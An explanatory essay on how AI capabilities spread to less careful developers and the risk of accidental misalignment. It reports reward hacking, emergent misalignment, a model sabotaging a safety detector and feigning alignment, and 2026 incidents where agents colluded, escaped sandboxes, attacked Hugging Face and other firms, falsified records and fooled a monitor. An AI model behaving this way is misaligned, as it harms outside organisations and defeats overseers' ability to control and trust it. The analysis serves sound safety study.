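# How powerful AI spreads to less careful developers, and the risk that one of them builds a misaligned system by accident

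## The risk and the argument behind it

Accidental misalignment occurs when developers unintentionally create an AI system that pursues aims they did not choose. A company, university laboratory or government agency can train such a system, or alter a well-behaved one until it becomes misaligned, and still believe that it works as planned. Writers on AI have worried about this since at least the 2000s, partly because one careless developer becomes more likely as more organisations gain the means to build powerful AI, and a severe enough failure would harm people outside the organisation that caused it.

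Suppose a small trading firm, seeking profit and perhaps some prestige, downloads a capable AI model that a larger developer has released. Its engineers train the model further, rewarding it whenever the recorded account balance rises, and over a few weeks the balance does rise. When they question the model about honesty and the law, it gives the same sensible answers as before. But the training has also rewarded it for misreporting losses and getting round limits the engineers had set, because both raised the recorded balance. Nobody at the firm tests for this or knows how to. If the model has roughly the abilities of a junior clerk, the firm loses money and possibly its licence. The same process could be catastrophic with a far more capable model, one that can earn money, copy itself to rented computers and obstruct attempts to switch it off.

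### Training, weights and alignment

Most current AI comes from deep learning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this method as translating ever larger amounts of data and computing power into better performance. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls short of what the developer asked for, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers don't write the resulting skills by hand, and no one can yet fully identify them by examining the weights.

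The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model and train it further, usually for much less than the original training cost. The trading firm did this with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download.

Alignment is the work of making a system's aims match what its developers intend. Here, having an aim means behaving in ways that steer towards some outcome across many different circumstances. Training acts only on the behaviour that the developer measures, and two models can behave alike in every test but differently outside the tests. Even frontier developers, who train the most capable systems of the day, face this difficulty. A less advanced firm that alters somebody else's model faces it too, often with less knowledge of how the model was made.

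### Misuse, accident and competition

AI could do large-scale harm because someone wants it to, because something goes wrong, or because rivalry pushes people into risks that none of them would choose alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks slightly more finely, into malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organisational accidents (accidental) and "rogue AIs" (internal). When a careless developer builds a misaligned system, the event falls under both organisational accidents and rogue AIs, because the system had a fault and people failed to check for it.

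Competition adds to the risk in a different way, by making people less careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that a contest between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people would encourage a race to the bottom on safety. They add that China does not yet appear intent on such a race.

Accident and misuse can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that releases an AI system with biological skills because it could speed up medicine and save lives. If someone later uses the system to make weapons, that person has misused it, but the well-meaning team made the misuse possible. In such a case, the least risk-averse group may determine the outcome, even if most other groups would have held back. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point in a chapter on malicious use, but the reasoning also applies to a release that goes wrong without anyone acting maliciously.

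### Who counts as untrustworthy

Developers called "untrustworthy" often lack time or resources rather than good character. Some skip tests they know they should run because a rival may launch first. AI Safety Fundamentals, a series of introductory courses, has published an outline of the governance problem that describes how this can trap even well-informed developers. A developer who expects a rival to deploy an unsafe system has a reason to cut corners and deploy first, believing its own system would at least be less dangerous. The rival can reason the same way. Other developers have enough time but too few resources. A small laboratory might be able to afford the computing time to alter a model, but not the specialists and repeated experiments that would reveal a fault.

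Even a rich, patient and public-spirited developer may be overconfident. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that developers are especially likely to misjudge the danger if the good arguments for it are complex and theoretical, or concern catastrophes that have never happened. An organisation can weigh such arguments in good faith and wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

An indifferent developer has heard the warning and does not much care. This can be rational in a narrow sense, because a developer who cuts corners to deploy early gets all the benefit and bears only a small fraction of the added risk to the world. But indifference has a limit, since even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need the world to survive if they are to pursue tenure or profit, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006).

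The same limit applies to people with smaller malicious aims. A fraudster who strips the safeguards from a model does not want a catastrophe, because fraud requires victims who have money. The fraud is misuse, but if the altered model goes on to cause harm that the fraudster never intended, that further harm is an accident. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, falls outside this group because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it wanted to bring about the end of the world.

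Which measures could help depends on why a developer is less careful. Better information might change an overconfident developer's mind, but it wouldn't give a poor laboratory money for precautions. A fine that deters an indifferent company would do little to deter a fraudster.

### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky stated the idea early and in full in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI by far was that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would knowingly push a button that causes a global catastrophe, but he worried about people who would push it while confident that it did something else. In his scenario, researchers pile up working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, and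 they vaguely expect the result to be friendly, much as early AI researchers had vaguely expected their neural networks to be intelligent. In his view, ignorance was not deadly if the researchers knew they were ignorant, but a mistaken belief that the system would be friendly could lead to catastrophe.

The chapter also sorts safety strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. Some need only one capable, well-funded group, others need a majority, and a few need everyone. Yudkowsky held that relying on a majority works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and he thought strategies that need everyone were impossible. He therefore put his hope in the first team, which would have to build a friendly AI on its first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

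Plans to share AI openly threatened that hope. In late 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Altman said that anything it developed would be available to everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with *Should AI Be Open?*, which begins with a parable about some well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a design that anyone can assemble from the parts of a Model T car engine, but a slightly wrong assembly destroys a hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week faulty assemblies have destroyed both hemispheres.

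Alexander then described a race between two figures. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he tests for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched, and the remaining hope is that the ablest researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and proceed at once. Openness then lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. Alexander extended Yudkowsky's argument by describing how careful people, for decent reasons, can themselves pass their work to careless ones.

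His case assumes that AI will improve quickly and be hard to control. He granted that if it improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it makes sense because sharing keeps any one owner from gaining too much power. He feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from a system with the intelligence of an animal to one far beyond people. Tests on the weaker system might then reveal little about the stronger one, and nobody would have time to repeat them. He also admitted that OpenAI's founders might know something he did not. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community over sharing and noted that many people feared concentrating the power to build such systems in a few hands.

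The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He thought its near-term effects were mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals. But he worried about its effects in the last stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them come close to the leader.

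When competitors are close behind, a careful leader loses two options it might need: pausing, and accepting a worse product for the sake of safety, such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. To illustrate the first, Bostrom supposed that a control mechanism takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A team that does the work may lose its lead to a less careful developer. He added that if enough developers are near the leading edge, one would expect at least one team to be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger group finds it harder to agree on restraint.

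Bostrom also responded to Altman's argument that openness would spread many AIs among many people, and that these would check the occasional bad one. He wrote that systems laboratories build from the same code may all contain the same flaw, and that many AIs together would not necessarily stay under human control or act in human interests. He was unsure of the net effect, because openness might produce more AI systems and a balance of power among them, or it might make them more alike.

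In the same paper he considered technologies that make destruction easy and protection difficult. His example was an engineered microorganism that many independent groups could make and that one of them would eventually release, perhaps by accident. He developed this idea in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom called the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people act from a wide range of motives.

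This made the argument apply to technology in general, not only AI, and shifted attention from the character of developers to the arrangements under which they work. In Bostrom's best-known example, a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home, the devastation depends on a few people wanting destruction, though he also allowed for technologies that devastate by accident. AI Safety Fundamentals applies the idea to accidents. Its outline warns of a period in which many actors have both the ability and the incentive to deploy catastrophically harmful AI without intending the harm, and says that a single actor with good intentions may be enough to cause it. Its evidence that AI spreads quickly is GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Within about a year and a half, roughly six developers, including some in China, South Korea and Israel, had released models of similar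 size.

### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree on a good deal, but their shared argument reduces to four claims:

1. People can build powerful AI before anyone understands it well enough to know what it will do.
2. The ability to build it spreads.
3. The developers who gain that ability differ in how much care they take.
4. One failure can harm everyone.

Any of the four claims could be false, but if all of them are true, the world's safety depends on the least careful developer, and precautions elsewhere cannot fully make up for the ones that developer fails to take.

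The argument assumes that developers will be able to build powerful AI before they know how to make it safe. This would be false if nobody could make a system powerful without first learning how it works, if ordinary training reliably produced the aims that developers intend, or if researchers finished dependable methods of alignment before dangerous systems existed. AI Safety Fundamentals assumes only a substantial delay between knowing how to build powerful AI and knowing how to build it safely, so the argument does not require alignment to be extraordinarily hard. It gives a reason to expect that delay: researchers may need the risky systems themselves as testbeds for safety work.

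The ability to build powerful AI would not spread if only a few organisations could afford to build a dangerous system, or if those few kept their methods and weights secret. Governments might also limit the spread by controlling an input that every developer needs. Bostrom observes that developers with access to the same open algorithms still have unequal computing power and data, so one of these might be that input. Slowing the spread could be enough, provided that safe methods were available before careless developers could build dangerous systems.

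The claim about differences in care could be wrong in two opposite ways. Every developer might take enough care, since a misaligned system would harm its developer too. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that self-preservation might almost be enough if something held competition in check. Or care might make hardly any difference. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said that "good" teams might be marginally less dangerous but that the outcome is the same once capabilities advance far enough. On that view, the least careful developer deserves no special attention, because the most careful one would cause the same disaster. A Lawfare review of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called its central thesis unproven.

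Finally, a failure might stay local. People could notice a misaligned system and cut it off, or other AI systems could contain it, as Altman hoped. Yudkowsky thought that the technology determines whether a failure stays local, and that people can no more decide this than they can decide the speed of light. The outcome depends partly on the pace of progress. After a sudden jump, one faulty system could be far stronger than anything available to stop it. If progress is gradual, a faulty system would face others of about the same ability, run by people who had already dealt with weaker versions of the same fault.

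## How a developer can build a misaligned system without knowing it

The trading firm's engineers had reason to trust their model because the recorded balance rose and the model gave sensible answers to questions about honesty. But a model that was hiding losses would have given them the same evidence. Engineers at the largest AI companies also find it hard to tell whether a model can be trusted, and in 2026 some of their models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

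### Why ability and intended aims come apart

Training needs a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly. For a programming task, this may be the share of automatic checks that a finished program passes. The developer wants a program that works, but the true quality of a piece of work is often expensive or impossible to compute, as Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez note in *Countdown-Code* (2026). So the developer uses a substitute score, and training adjusts the model's weights towards whatever raises it.

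Training reliably makes a model more capable, because ability raises its score on nearly every task. A model's aims affect its score only when they change its behavior in a way the checks detect. For example, one model might try to write working programs while another tries to pass the checks. As long as honest work is the easiest way to pass, both write the same programs and get the same score, so training cannot favor one over the other.

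Faulty training tasks favour models that cheat over models that don't. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are impossible as written. A model that never cheats can complete at most 80, while a model that cheats whenever it gets stuck may get credit for all 100 and so earn more reward. The developer did not ask for cheating and may not know which tasks are broken. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend.

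In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its own training runs rewarded models for taking shortcuts. In one task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In another, a post on a practice social media site had to show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The model took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI added that users sometimes want a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to allow.

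Developers test their models before release, but tests cover only some situations. If a model misbehaves at random in one run out of 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90. A million uses would then produce about a hundred failures. More tests would eventually catch a random fault like this, but not one that appears only in circumstances the tests never include, such as an unusual format or a real opportunity to cheat. Large models can also reason about how people evaluate them, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary machine.

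### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers who start from somebody else's model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the work they want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. They used conversations in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. After this training the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The original experiment tested the models with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". The misaligned models also scored 47.4% on a standard test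 of truthfulness, lower than the original model.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the conversation presented as teaching material. So faulty code alone does not seem to be the cause. Dubiński and colleagues discuss one interpretation, that examples of unexplained harm shift the model towards playing a generally malicious assistant, a character it then also plays in other conversations.

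Other researchers have since found the effect with different material. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields, including car maintenance, and got broad misalignment each time. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, when the scoring favoured bad advice. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training subject, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned.

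These rates come from data that researchers made bad on purpose. When the OpenAI team trained models on data that people had produced naturally, it saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned. The team also found that after a model was trained on insecure code, training it on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely, at least on the team's tests.

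Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such a repair may only hide the problem. They trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to format answers as pieces of Python code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove it either.

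In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave normal answers to a user bored on a road trip but misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

Someone who modifies a borrowed model is likely to be in this position. A small company might train the model on several thousand examples from its own files and a purchased collection, without noticing that a few per cent of them are bad. The good examples would dilute the bad ones, and the model would pass the usual tests. To find the fault, the company would have to test in conditions that resemble the bad examples, but it wouldn't know which examples were bad. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, and nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary commercial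 fine-tuning. But the experiments do show that training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others.

### When a model learns to cheat

In the insecure-code experiment, people wrote the harmful examples. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, the model found the bad behaviour itself during training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and feign good behaviour, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

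Further training on human feedback, the standard remedy, made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to do something forbidden learns to do forbidden things in general. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting to train its commercial models.

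Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They made the automatic checks wrong on 103 programming problems, so that an honest solution would fail, and again gave the model hints. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end, and its misalignment rose as it cheated more often. Misalignment did not rise in the other runs. One of their tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, and another gave it a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

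Inoculation prompting also worked for Jose and Stastny, although they report that another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models it used. Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, so a developer who checked the training by questioning the model would have concluded that it had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.

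Both experiments gave the model hints, which makes cheating more likely than in ordinary training. But a model can also learn to cheat without hints. Khalifa and colleagues studied distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. They found that if only 1% of those outputs contained cheating, the new model learned to cheat too, and the cheating resurfaced when they trained it further with rewards. A small laboratory that copies a stronger model's work to save money would have to check nearly every example to rule this out. The trading firm is more directly exposed, because it rewards its model for a number that the model can falsify.

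### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools without a person approving each step. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to be isolated, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Starting on July 8, agents found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

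Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their instructions limited them to one weakness in one target program, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

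The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible as written. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to copy. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected an examiner to read their records and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had set up no such examiner, and a simpler form of cheating would have passed.

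OpenAI gives two further causes. It had trained the models to persist for very long periods, and the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it became to exceed its limits. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding computers had increased as training went on. OpenAI is the only source for this explanation, because its agreement with METR excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

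Axios described earlier warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Four days later, after another alarm, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

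Anthropic searched its records and on July 30 disclosed three incidents of its own. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic says that in all four, its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic's researchers later re-ran the episode from the same point.

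In August, Kimi K3, a model whose weights had been released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Avcioglu (2026) reported this for Anadolu Agency, relying on Frontier Security, an American research firm. The firm said that Kimi K3 had not tried to break into outside websites, and its founder added that the public version lacks safeguards against such behaviour. The case rests on this one account, so it is much weaker evidence than the others. If the account is accurate, though, any developer can download the model that escaped and run it without Moonshot's knowledge.

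### What a weaker team would lack

OpenAI and Anthropic employ many of the field's specialists, but the behaviour still surprised them. Anthropic says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. But both companies had the means to find out what had happened and stop it.

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI's security tools raised alarms in June and July, even if staff misjudged the early ones.
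- **Logs.** Anthropic found the January incident in stored records months later, and could then search roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for others. It found no more of similar severity.
- **Specialist staff.** OpenAI assembled teams from across the company and hired outside security experts. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse the agents' records.
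- **The power to shut down.** By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its weights.

A university group or small firm that runs a downloaded model on rented computers may have none of these. It might not notice the problem until a victim complains, and the victim would first have to work out where the attack came from. If the developer has already published its altered weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies.

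Even good records may not reveal what a model did. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, apparently as trials. Its investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

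### Bad security or misaligned aims

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the Hugging Face case can be explained without invoking misaligned AI. The writers, who cover technology and the environment and claim no expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training rewarded cheating that nobody had caught, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured sandbox, with the standard safeguards off. They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a biological weapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack a website.

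People close to the incidents have said similar things. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures, because in its reasoning Claude kept describing the internet as part of a simulation.

Much of this is right, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But the open connection explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they attacked them. In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation after rerunning the models from various points in the recorded episodes. Stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the same model,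 shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reasoning biased towards carrying on and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

In a further experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the model attacked outside organisations even after describing them as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned in tests that offered no score to chase, and the researchers found the problem very hard to detect with ordinary tests. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training contributed to the real incidents.

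So the Breakthrough essay's explanation and the misalignment explanation largely describe the same events. When training rewards cheating that nobody detects, a developer can end up with a system whose aims it did not choose, and this requires no volition or malice. The charge of incoherence is also much weaker if "misaligned" refers only to aims the developers did not intend. Under that definition, a system that hacks a website against instructions is misaligned, but one that builds a weapon on request is being misused.

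The essay's claim that nobody has shown dangerous misalignment in a commercial model with reasonable safeguards is better supported. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is reassuring about those companies' products, but less so about a developer who downloads a model and adds no safeguards.

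The evidence about far more capable systems is mixed. The incidents confirm, outside the laboratory, that a model can do well in training and testing and then cause harm that its developer neither wanted nor foresaw. They do not show a model seeking power or pursuing plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation in their model. Greater ability may even make such harm less likely. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world, and it expects cheating in training to become harder to prevent as models improve. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it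 a major warning shot and possibly the last. The investigation did not assess whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because that was outside its agreed scope.

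## Why building a given level of AI gets cheaper

Few organisations can afford to train models like the ones that broke into outside systems in 2026, but the price of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to recognise objects in photographs. Reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

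### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues explain the falling price with two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on training, which buys b operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Training then turns those operations into a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a given amount of computing yields if the developer has enough data. Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = f_a(f_h(i)).

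Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. Performance rises smoothly with computing power, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

Both functions improve over time. Chip makers sell more computing per dollar, and researchers find methods that need less computing, so the same investment i buys higher performance p next year than it does today. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It leads to the access effect, which is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. If a level costs $100 million this year, the same money will buy more than that level next year, so a developer who wants only the old level can spend less. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe described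 both effects earlier, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), for methods that save data rather than computing.

### Leaders first, others later

Three hypothetical developers have different budgets that stay constant from year to year: one company spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller company spends moderately, and an academic group spends very little. Capability X appears once performance passes some threshold, which none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the leader crosses the threshold, then the smaller company, and eventually the academic group. By then, the leader's unchanged budget buys much higher performance, and the leader has probably found other capabilities beyond X.

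The leading developer will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, though its tests may miss it. But some specialised models need far less computing, so a developer could build a dangerous one without a leader's budget. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did.

Pilz and colleagues mainly discuss misuse, but they also consider models that nobody can control. Suppose a leading developer correctly judges that its new model is uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it. As efficiency improves, more developers will be able to train an equivalent model, and any of them may fail to recognize that it is uncontrollable. The leader might normally use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones, but it can't safely use models it can't control.

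This picture assumes constant spending, but the leaders keep spending more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and that the computing behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That widens the lead, although Pilz and colleagues expect such growth to last only a limited time. A ceiling on useful performance would narrow the lead. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains little from improving them while others catch up.

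A wide lead offers only limited reassurance about accidents, because a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe when it goes wrong remains that powerful after someone else builds a better one.

### How fast the inputs improve

Hardware is the easier input to measure because chips have prices and rated speeds. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Performance per dollar barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These estimates use purchase prices, so a small laboratory that rents its chips may see a different trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives nearly the same rate, about 1.5-fold a year, for computing in general over six decades.

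Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which most writers round to three. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. It left out improvements in post-training, which later teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

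Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They first combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. Then they assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computing F as

C = k log F + b

where k is how much extra computing helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, using three generations of its Llama models with four models in each. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C fixed, the computing required therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

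This estimate is very sensitive to errors in k, because k is in the exponent. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of about fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. Across all three generations, the plausible range is from no progress to fiftyfold.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a standard index of ability. For each score, he tracked the least computing any developer had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was close to 60-fold. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release,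 with roughly a tenth of the training computing, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold per year.

The numbers differ so much partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, the speed at which others can reproduce a leader's results, so he counted improvements in post-training and included models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded such models because they wanted to know what a developer could achieve with its own training compute. Scher's choice is better for studying how AI spreads, since an imitator can use whatever help it finds.

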